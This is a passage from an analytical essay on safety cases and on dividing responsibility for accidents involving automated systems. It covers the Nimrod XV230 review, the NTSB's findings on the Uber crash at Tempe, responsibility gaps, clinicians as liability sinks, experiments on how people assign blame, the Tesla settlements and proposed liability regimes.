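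The victim's mother, Trish Knight, said an investigator told her that Baber had answered "no comment" to every question. She also said BAE employees had sent identical letters declining to help. BAE told Owen that they had no legal obligation to take part.

### Shorter safety cases and named owners

Haddon-Cave did not want to abolish safety cases, which he called invaluable when people used them properly. He wanted the MOD to rename them "Risk Cases", so that their writers would start by looking for dangers instead of assuming that the aircraft was safe. They should be:

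- succinct
- home-grown, meaning that the MOD and the services write them instead of paying industry to do it
- accessible
- proportionate
- easy to understand
- "document-lite"

He also wanted the people who fly and maintain aircraft to have a major role in writing them.

Each type of aircraft would have a single Risk Case for its whole life, backed by one register of risks and owned by the regulator. This would make it clear who has to keep the document up to date, but a regulator that owns the Risk Case is not well placed to check it independently.

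Haddon-Cave also complained that he had seen safety arguments drawn on charts several yards long, and he warned that people find comfort in complexity. The York group's responsibility models could have the same problem. In the review, Haddon-Cave shared the concerns of experts including John McDermid, a member of the York group. Among these was the view that a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe".

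The MOD set up a regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, after the review. Its rules make named senior officers, known as duty holders, personally accountable for the risk to life from the flying they oversee. An outside adviser's signature therefore no longer obscures who accepted the risk.

In September 2026 the MOD's equipment organisation marked the 20th anniversary of the crash in NAD Group's *Remembering Nimrod XV230*. By its own assessment, individual responsibility is embedded in its daily work. Its engineering director acknowledged "significant resource challenges" and said they must not become a distraction from safety. Haddon-Cave had described the same danger in his account of the years before the crash.

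### The last six seconds at Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving software was approaching at about 45 mph, the speed limit. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructed what happened from the car's data:

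| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
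| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; it planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; it began a one-second delay before braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gently |

The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

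The sensors had therefore detected Herzberg in time, but the software could not predict where she was going. Each time it reclassified her, it ignored her previous positions and predicted her path as if she had just appeared. Those positions showed her moving steadily across two lanes, which made it clear that she was crossing the road. The software also had no provision for pedestrians who crossed away from crosswalks.

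Uber trained its operators for this situation on a closed course with motorised dummies, some of which represented jaywalkers. Operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while testing the cars. The software's designers had left out this common hazard, even though the people who trained the operators knew about it.

### Why the car did not brake hard

Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so when the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began.

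After the one second was up, the software braked hard only if this could prevent the collision within set limits, including a maximum deceleration of 7 metres per second squared. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. It was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

That rule mattered at Tempe, where the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and travelling at 43 mph with 1.2 seconds left. Braking at 7 metres per second squared would not have stopped it in time, but if the brakes had taken hold at once, it could have slowed the car to roughly 20 mph at impact. A pedestrian is much more likely to survive being hit at that speed than at 39 mph.

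The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said the two systems were incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided a collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse.

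After the crash, Uber fixed the incompatibility by changing its radar frequencies and working with Volvo on a way to choose between braking commands. It also removed the one-second delay, brought back a second person in each car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. In a simulation with Uber's new software, the car started braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact and did not hit Herzberg.

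### One operator and very few checks

Until autumn 2017, each Uber test car had two people in it. The one in the driver's seat watched the road, and the other watched the car's planned path on a laptop and recorded anything unusual. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, saying that a new tablet had made the recording simple enough. The change also let Uber run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber's rival Cruise used two people per car.

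The NTSB found that the tablet simplified the work, but that removing the second person increased the demands on the remaining operator. A second person might also have seen Herzberg or noticed that the operator was looking down.

The operator looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She did so 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and back up about 1 second before it. The camera's view did not include her phone, but records showed her account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but its data showed she had not touched it for 19 minutes.

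An attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. In a police test at the same time of night, an officer could see a person with a bicycle from 637 feet away, which a car at 45 mph covers in nearly 10 seconds. The officer was driving slowly and knew what to look for, so an ordinary driver might have needed to be closer to see the person.

The operator had driven this route in autonomous mode 73 times. The NTSB calls her inattention a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber had reason to expect such inattention, because between April 2017 and February 2018 it identified 18 operators who had broken its ban on phones. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. But managers usually checked the video only after someone reported a possible violation, and investigators found no evidence that anyone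 had reviewed this operator's video before the crash.

Uber's test division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department and nobody whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. The head of operations was supposed to do the safety manager's work as well. The division had no formal safety plan, and no document set out who was responsible for assessing risk. Neither the federal government nor Arizona required Uber to submit a safety assessment before testing.

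### Findings and legal outcomes

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software because of her phone. It listed Uber's risk assessment, supervision and measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three shortcomings to a poor safety culture. Ryan and colleagues used the NTSB's report and other sources to draw a responsibility model of the crash. Their labels, the findings and the legal outcomes fit together as follows:

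| | NTSB finding | Responsibility after the crash | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Her inattention was the probable cause | Moral answerability and criminal liability | Pleaded guilty to endangerment |
| Uber | Its poor management of safety contributed | Moral answerability as an institution | No criminal liability, according to prosecutors; civil claim settled |
| Driving software | It never recognised a pedestrian or predicted her path | Causal only | None possible |
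| Elaine Herzberg | Crossing where she did, while impaired by drugs, contributed | Causal | None |

Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The operator was charged with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to a lesser offence in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation. Uber settled with Herzberg's family without admitting liability.

The legal outcomes distinguish between the operator and Uber much more sharply than the findings do. The prosecutors may still have been right, because poor management can contribute to a death without being a crime, and the operator had broken a clear rule. But someone who knew only the legal outcomes would think the crash was almost entirely due to the operator's use of her phone.

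The York model assigns the software causal responsibility for its late warning. The warning was late partly because of the classification errors, but also because people at Uber had decided that the software should wait one second before warning the operator. A complete model would include that decision and whoever approved it.

The model could also include more actors. The NTSB listed the Arizona Department of Transportation's weak oversight as a contributing factor, whereas Ryan and colleagues concentrate on the federal regulator. Beside the place where Herzberg crossed, the central reservation had a decorative brick pattern that looked like a path, although there were signs telling pedestrians not to cross. The city replaced the bricks with rocks after the crash. The NTSB did not list the pattern as a cause, but it would be reasonable to ask a city engineer about it.

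### Documents or an inquiry's powers

Haddon-Cave named people in every organisation that worked on the Nimrod safety case. The NTSB's findings on Tempe refer to Uber only as a company, which Ryan and colleagues give as an example of the problem of many hands. Two obvious explanations for the difference are that Uber lacked documents and that Haddon-Cave may have had more power to get answers.

Haddon-Cave had less power and independence than the NTSB. His review had no statutory powers, worked in MOD offices and borrowed some of its staff from the ministry. The NTSB can compel witnesses to testify and companies to produce documents. But Haddon-Cave had instructions to say who was responsible, whereas the NTSB investigates causes and does not assign blame. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists the chief of staff of Uber's test division as a member of the group that examined the software.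 This is a sensible way to get technical information, but it would be unsuitable for an inquiry into which Uber managers were at fault.

Documents alone were not enough for the RAF police to bring anyone to trial either. The police were investigating conduct recorded in the same safety case, but they needed evidence that could support a criminal conviction, and nearly everyone they approached refused to give a statement. Haddon-Cave, by contrast, only had to decide whether someone had fallen below a reasonable standard.

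The safety case let Haddon-Cave compare what BAE had left open with what the MOD and QinetiQ then signed, and ask the people involved to explain the difference. An inquiry into Uber with the same instructions would have had to find out from emails and interviews who decided to put one operator in each car. It could have started with the head of operations, whom the NTSB identified as the person with the safety manager's duties. So Haddon-Cave's instructions seem to be the main reason that the Nimrod inquiry produced names, and the documents helped him connect each name to particular failures. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on only two accidents.

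A civil trial might have served a similar purpose at Tempe, since the family's lawyers could have questioned Uber's managers under oath. Ryan and colleagues call the settlement a missed opportunity and point out that companies may settle partly to keep lawyers from examining their operations. But the family had no obligation to spend years in court to help future claimants.

The operator could be identified without an inquiry because she was alone in the car. The camera, which Uber had rarely used to check on its operators, recorded where she was looking.

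### What a responsibility model could have changed

Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that they drew their Tempe model with knowledge of the accident. A fairer test is to ask what a team could have found in early 2018, using only what people at Uber already knew:

| Guideword | Problem | Decision that needed an owner |
|---|---|---|
| Overloaded | One operator watches the road and records events | Removing the second person |
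| Missing | Nobody routinely checks operators' videos, although some have used phones | How often to check, and who does it |
| Insufficient | The software has no provision for jaywalkers, whom operators often meet | Whether to test it on these roads |
| Late | The operator gets no alert when the software delays braking | Approving the delay |
| Misassigned | The head of operations is also the safety manager | Who can stop a test that operations wants to run |

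Any of these could have led to a change that saved Herzberg. Restoring the second person in the car is the clearest example, because it required no new technology. If Uber had rejected the idea, a record of who did so and why would have given investigators and the family's lawyers a specific decision to ask about.

The model could not have made Uber act. Ryan and colleagues cite Carl Macrae's finding that staff were under pressure to deliver because people feared for the organisation's survival, and that the company discouraged them from raising safety concerns. A team in that position might leave the awkward questions out of its diagram, or include them only for a manager to mark them as tolerable, as the MOD team did with Hazard H73. No regulator would have seen the diagram unless Uber chose to share it.

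It would not necessarily have changed the legal outcomes either. Prosecutors could still have decided that Uber's failings were not criminal, and Uber could still have settled. The operator might have been worse off, because the model would have recorded that watching the road was her job. It would have helped her only if it also showed that Uber knew how hard it is to watch a machine that rarely fails, and had left her to do it alone.

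## Why good records can leave blame unsettled

A company can record every decision honestly and still leave an injured person unable to show who was at fault. The flaw that the record reveals may not have caused her injury, or so many people may have contributed to the injury that none of them seems to blame. The record may also draw attention to an operator who could not have prevented the injury.

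### Proving that a recorded flaw caused the harm

Suppose the diabetes predictor rates a patient from a deprived area as low risk. She gets no treatment and has a heart attack. The developer admitted in the safety case that the training data contained too few patients like her, so her lawyer has written proof of a flaw. But the developer's lawyer points out that the tool also makes mistakes about patients who are well represented in the data, so the flaw may not have caused this one.

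In *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022) examined cases involving cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in schools. They argue that an expert would struggle to prove fault or a defect even when the defendant cooperates and hands over its documentation, training data and logs. A trained model learns statistical associations instead of causes, so it may fail to recognise a familiar object under different lighting. Its workings are also opaque, and if it keeps learning, it may have changed since the accident.

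Statistics can help show whether poor data caused a particular mistake. Assume, as before, that the tool is wrong about 20% of deprived patients, and that with better data it would have been wrong about only 5%. If the poor data added mistakes without preventing any, it caused 15 of every 20, so there is a 75% chance that it caused any particular one. An English civil court asks whether something is more likely than not, so a 75% chance could be enough, although judges have sometimes been reluctant to treat figures about a group as proof about one person.

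The same reasoning fails when the flaw is smaller. If the developer had reduced the error rate to 8%, the tool would make 80 mistakes about 1,000 deprived patients, and the data would account for about 30 of them. Each of the 80 patients could show only a 37.5% chance that the data were to blame, so all 80 would lose in court, even though the flaw had affected about 30 of them. On this approach, a claimant can win only if the flaw more than doubled the error rate.

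Engineers could also test the individual patient's case. Training involves random choices, so they could train 20 versions of the model on the original data and 20 on better data, then run her record through all 40. If 18 of the versions trained on better data rated her as high risk and only 6 of the others did, the data probably made the difference. This test is possible only if the developer kept the original data and someone has found better data.

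*On the Legal Aspects of Responsible AI* (Onitiu, Yazdanpanah and colleagues) recommends that developers of medical AI build causal models, which map how a change to the algorithm could lead to harm. An investigator could compare the accident with that map, but the map would contain only the causes the developers had thought of.

Legal presumptions, such as those in the EU's new product liability directive, let a court award compensation without this proof. They address the patient's financial problem well, but they don't establish what caused the injury, so the engineers still would not know whether their data hurt this patient.

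### Harm that nobody could control or foresee

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. He reasoned that people are responsible only if they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer gives the operator control by explaining what the machine will do. For example, someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

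Machines that learn in use do not fit this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift adapts to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own program since leaving the factory. A machine that learns by trial and error also has to make errors, so an error does not prove that a programmer did anything wrong. Matthias thought society had to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap.

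Many AI systems do not learn in use. Onitiu and colleagues note that many approved medical devices use "locked" models, which always give the same output for the same input, so the manufacturer controls when they change. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) explains why a gap can arise even then. Designers cannot fully specify how a car should behave in a busy city. The car's software might detect a pedestrian with 83% confidence in one video frame and only 26% in the next, although a person would see no difference between the frames. The engineers did not intend this and cannot easily explain it.

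Burton and colleagues suggest that, before release, engineers work with lawyers and people who know the setting to discuss difficult situations, such as whether a car should cross a solid white line to avoid an obstacle. The group compares its judgements about these cases with its general principles and revises either until the two agree, a method philosophers call reflective equilibrium. This gives designers more control over what they require the car to do. It does not help much with the disappearing pedestrian, because everyone already agrees that the car should detect her.

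A better reply to Matthias is that people can be responsible for accepting a risk even if they can't predict each error. The head of perception at the city car company knows that about 1 in 1,000 warnings will come late, though not which ones. The executive who approved the release can explain why that rate was acceptable. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. Burton and colleagues add that ignorance does not excuse people when it results from their negligence.

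This reply covers every hazard that a competent team would have identified, at least in general terms, but not harm of a kind that nobody could reasonably have expected. In those cases, Munch and colleagues, discussed in Ryan and colleagues' white paper, see some advantages in a responsibility gap. They say it spares people unfair blame, and that giving a decision to AI can relieve people of the burden of making it.

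Ryan and colleagues reject this as a reason to leave gaps alone. They want to find gaps early so that nobody is exposed to unfair blame and engineers can learn from mistakes. They are right about what to do before an accident, but after one that was truly unforeseeable, Munch and colleagues have the better argument, because blaming the nearest engineer would achieve nothing. Somebody other than the company should decide whether the accident was unforeseeable, since the company has an interest in saying it was.

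### Thousands of small contributions

Thousands of missing test results can spoil a database even though no single one matters, as with the diabetes predictor's training data. Each member of the clinic staff can truthfully say that the patient would have got the same prediction even if they had done their own job perfectly.

Holding the organisation responsible works well when one organisation controlled everything that contributed to the harm. A hospital, for example, decides how many staff to hire, how to train them and whether to check their records. A court can order the hospital to pay without working out which nurse missed which test.

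Assigning blame is harder when the contributors worked for 200 clinics, a volunteer software project and a contractor that has since closed. It is then best to find whoever could have rejected the combined result. The developer, not the clinics, chose to train a predictor on the clinics' records, and it could have tested the data first. Developers sometimes excuse faults in ordinary software by saying that bugs are inevitable. Ryan and colleagues doubt that this excuse will work for safety-critical systems, because most regulators already expect developers of such systems to look for bugs.

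Making an organisation pay compensation does not determine which of its members should explain their actions. A manager who hid a bad test result may keep her job while shareholders, or taxpayers in the case of a public hospital, pay the compensation. The organisation still needs a record of who made the important decisions.

### Operators who absorb the blame

A safety case can also make blame less fair by giving the operator a task that no one could perform. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone". *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) explains the term as disproportionate blame for human operators who have limited control over an automated system. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company that made it, much as a car's crumple zone protects passengers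 by absorbing the force of a collision.

*Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) describes how this could happen to doctors. In the usual design, the AI system recommends a treatment, such as insulin, and the clinician accepts it or makes her own decision. NHS guidance requires a healthcare professional to take the final decision and warns that she may be legally accountable for it. But she may not know that the tool is less accurate for some ethnic groups. Developers have a commercial reason to leave the final decision to her, because they can bring a tool to market faster and more cheaply if it only supports her decision.

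The patient's lawyer also has reasons to sue the clinician. A product liability claim requires the lawyer to find and prove a defect in an opaque system, and Lawton and colleagues think that English product liability law does not cover software supplied without hardware. A negligence claim against the clinician needs less evidence, and her employer has the money to pay. She could try to recover some of the damages from the developer, but she would have to prove that the developer was liable, and a contract might rule out such a claim.

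The intellectual property firm Marks & Clerk describes a problem raised by Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors against claims. A doctor may face a negligence claim for rejecting good advice from an AI tool or for following bad advice.

### Experiments on dividing blame

People may blame an operator even when they understand that she could not have prevented the accident. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) gave 250 people a story about a car that drives itself for a long time, suddenly asks the driver to take over and then crashes. Each participant read one of five versions, in which the driver was paying attention, choosing a podcast, reading the news, wondering what to have for dinner or daydreaming about a holiday.

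Participants rated each party's responsibility out of 100. Ratings for the car and its manufacturer were an estimated 65 and 56 points lower than the driver's. Participants recognised that distracted drivers were less able to take over, but did not blame them any less. They also gave a driver whose mind had wandered roughly the same blame as one who had chosen to read the news.

*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* seems to show the opposite. Its 198 participants read about crashes caused by a human or a machine driver, and they blamed the machine more for the same mistakes. But each participant judged only one driver, whereas Beckers and colleagues' participants could choose between a person and a machine, which is closer to what happens when a driver supervises an automated system.

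Blame can also move to the victim. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 American mock jurors to divide the fault for harms involving generative AI, such as the deletion of a business's files by an AI system. About 36% gave some fault to the AI itself. The researchers then told all the jurors that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide it again.

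In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, participants moved at least part of the AI's share to the user or the victim, though they could have moved all of it to the company that deployed the AI. Many were scaling up everyone else's percentages to reach 100, but in 27% of the answers, the user or victim received more than scaling would explain.

One participant changed the shares like this:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
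|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

If the victim had lost $100,000 and the law reduced her compensation by her share of the fault, the first answer would cost her $10,000 and the second $25,000. The participants were not judging car crashes or medical mistakes, so the percentages could be quite different in a safety-critical case.

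For doctors, much depends on whether the AI was right. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed something on a scan. In one case, the radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain:

| What participants knew about the AI | Share who sided with the patient |
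|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | Over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants knew how often its "all clear" results were wrong | One-third |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The researchers later tested whether the way the radiologist worked affected how people judged him. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 people read about an AI system that had correctly flagged the scan. When the radiologist looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, nearly 75% of participants thought he had failed in his duty of care. This fell to 53% when he had also looked at it before seeing the result. He missed the bleed in both cases, so the patient was no better off. Evidence of a careful procedure seems to affect how people judge a mistake, although reading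 every scan twice would take time away from other patients.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked people to imagine judging a doctor whose chemotherapy had harmed a patient. The doctor had given either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the AI had recommended one or the other. American adults rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7:

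| | AI recommended this dose | AI recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Unusual dose | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Agreeing with the AI added about 0.4 points whichever dose the doctor chose. German doctors, who would advise the court as experts in such a case, also thought it less reasonable to reject the AI's advice when it recommended standard care. So doctors in the bind that Medical Protection describes may face more risk if they overrule the AI than if they follow it. That would be a bad incentive if the safety case relies on doctors to catch the AI's mistakes.

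A safety case could protect operators by including the tool's error rates and evidence of what a person can realistically do. The radiology results suggest that error rates would help a doctor in court, at least if the AI made the same mistake as the doctor. Beckers and colleagues' results are less encouraging, because their participants knew that the driver had little chance of preventing the accident and blamed her anyway. Unlike a real jury, however, they received no instructions from a judge about reasonable care.

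Lawton and colleagues suggest a safer task for the AI. It could predict the results of each treatment instead of recommending one, and the doctor and patient could then discuss those predictions. The doctor would still be liable for a careless decision, but she would understand the decision.

### One accident with four answers

The four senses of responsibility can also point to four different parties. In this invented example, a French hospital buys a scanner in 2028. The scanner's AI software, which the manufacturer bought from a supplier, moves urgent scans to the top of the doctors' list.

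An update makes the software misread scans taken with a low-dose setting that only this hospital uses. The supplier's engineers tested the update thoroughly and had no reason to expect the problem. According to the safety case, a hospital technician should check 50 scans after every update. The operations director knows this but sends the technician to another department and cancels the check. A patient with a collapsed lung waits nine hours and suffers brain damage.

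| Sense of responsibility | Party | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Supplier's engineers | They wrote the update, although they took reasonable care |
| Role | Technician | The check was his job, although the director stopped him from doing it |
| Legal | Scanner company | It is strictly liable for a defective product |
| Moral | Operations director | She should explain why she cancelled the check |

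Some parties have more than one kind of responsibility. Cancelling the check also helped cause the injury, and the patient could sue the hospital for negligence. She sues the scanner company because she does not have to prove that anyone there was careless. The engineers' test records would help them if someone accused them of negligence, but the records do not reduce what the company owes her.

The supplier's contract requires it to repay the scanner company for any defect in the software. The supplier therefore bears the cost instead of the hospital, even though the supplier's engineers did careful work and the hospital's director cancelled the check. The contract settles only who pays, so the director still has to explain her decision.

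A good safety case can clear up most of this confusion, because it lets an investigator answer each question separately. But it can't stop other people from treating one answer as settling the rest. For example, the director might tell reporters that the scanner company must be at fault for the accident because it paid the compensation.

### Writing for the defence

The company that writes the safety case usually has the most to lose if the document reveals a problem. An engineer might write in the hazard log, "The car may not detect cyclists at dusk." A lawyer worried about a lawsuit might change this to "Detection performance varies with ambient light." Both statements are true, but an assessor would know what to test only from the engineer's version.

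An independent assessor can ask for the engineer's original entry and the raw test results. This is a good remedy for vague writing, but it does not help if the engineer was too frightened to write anything. Naming the owner of every task could make that fear worse, because it gives lawyers and managers someone to blame.

Many safety specialists recommend a **just culture**, in which staff can report mistakes and concerns without fear of blame. This culture does not excuse someone who knowingly takes an unjustified risk or hides evidence. Ryan and colleagues ask who is answerable rather than who is to blame, partly to encourage honest reporting.

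Lawton and colleagues describe how medical accidents also affect the clinicians involved, who can suffer depression and post-traumatic stress. Some take their own lives. Learning from the accident can help them cope, but learning is hard when nobody can explain why the AI made its mistake.

A just culture should produce more honest records, but a company can promise only how it will treat its own staff. It can't stop a prosecutor or a claimant's lawyer from using an engineer's report in court. Legislators could protect some reports, much as American law keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of claims for damages. But an injured person might then lose the evidence she needs to prove her case. It would be fairer to protect the person who reports a mistake from punishment and still let the injured person use the report against the company.

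### Lawsuits that end before trial

Even if the record is complete and candid, no court will rule on blame if the parties settle first. Tesla ended two lawsuits over fatal crashes this way in 2026. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) reported on 1 July that Tesla had recently settled with the daughter of Johna Story. A Tesla using Full Self-Driving hit Story at high speed on an Arizona highway in 2023, after she got out of her car to help direct traffic around a crash that had happened in blinding sunlight. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a crash linked to Tesla's automation technology.

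In September Tesla settled with the family of Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, before a trial due to start on 26 October. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Its Autopilot Fire Truck Case* reports that his Model S, with Autopilot on, hit a fire engine that was blocking a Californian motorway with its lights flashing. Autopilot had been active for about 12 minutes, and the car's data reportedly showed that he had mostly kept contact with the steering wheel, but that contact doesn't prove he was watching the road. A jury would have had to decide how to divide the fault between him and Tesla.

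The terms of both settlements are secret. As with Uber's settlement over the Tempe crash, the public does not learn how a jury would have divided the fault, and appeal judges do not get a chance to clarify the law.

Some information still becomes public. Before the second settlement, Judge Vince Chhabria let the family's misrepresentation claims continue and found the name "Autopilot" to be "plausibly misleading". After Story's death, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration investigated Full Self-Driving, and in 2026 it began a more intensive stage called an engineering analysis. The agency found that, in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect that glare or other common conditions were impairing its cameras until immediately before the crash. Tesla says it has changed the cameras on older cars.

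A public investigation like this is a good substitute for a trial if the aim is to make cars safer, but it does little to settle who should pay, because the regulator does not divide fault between the driver and the company.

### Changing who has to pay

Several proposals would make compensation depend less on proving who was careless:

| Proposal | What the injured person would have to show | Main problem |
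|---|---|---|
| Shift the burden of proof | Enough evidence for the court to presume fault or causation | A careful company may have to pay because it can't prove its innocence |
| Strict liability for defects | A defect that caused the injury | Both can be hard to prove for AI |
| Strict liability for risky activities | That the risk led to the injury | Lawmakers have to decide which activities count |
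| Treat AI like an employee | That the AI performed worse than it should have | Nobody has agreed on the standard |
| Joint and several liability | That a defendant with money was partly at fault | A defendant with 1% of the fault may pay for nearly everything |
| No-fault compensation | An injury that the scheme covers | Companies may have less reason to prevent accidents |

Fernández Llorca and colleagues conclude that the law should make it easier for victims to prove their cases. Shifting the burden of proof to the developer would help the patient with the wrong diabetes prediction, because the developer has the data and the engineers. It would also reward developers for keeping good records, since a developer that had deleted its training data could not run the test with 40 models and would probably lose.

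One argument for treating AI like an employee is that a hospital pays when a nurse carelessly injures a patient, so it should not escape liability by replacing the nurse with a machine. Burton and colleagues propose "tech neutrality" to stop the law from distorting an organisation's choice of technology in this way. But Lawton and colleagues point out that a court would need to know whether to compare the AI with a reasonable clinician or a reasonable AI system. A developer might object to the higher human standard, but that would mean admitting that its product was worse than a doctor.

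Nguyen and colleagues favour joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. Under this rule, a victim who lost $100,000 and was 1% at fault could recover $99,000 from a rich company that was also 1% at fault, even though a penniless user was responsible for the other 98%. This would protect victims from users who can't pay, but it would be very hard on a company that contributed so little, and the company might respond by keeping fewer records of its minor mistakes.

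In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) opposes most new laws for particular technologies. He argues that lawmakers cannot predict how a technology will develop, that large companies influence the rules, and that the rules soon go out of date. He says courts can instead apply general principles of liability to new cases, as they did with earlier inventions. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 supports his point about outdated rules, since lawyers now doubt that it covers downloaded software. But courts can develop the law only if cases reach them, and a company that expects to lose an important case can pay to settle it.

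No-fault compensation would avoid most of these arguments, because an insurer or public fund would pay the injured person without anyone having to prove carelessness. Lawton and colleagues discuss a related proposal in which clinicians and software developers pool their risks through insurance. The insurer could preserve the incentive to prevent accidents by charging more to a developer whose safety case was weak or whose tool had harmed more patients.

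Under a no-fault scheme, the patient would get her money faster, but her lawyer would no longer have a reason to question the developer's managers or search its records. The scheme would therefore need an independent investigator with the power to demand the safety case and interview the people named in it.
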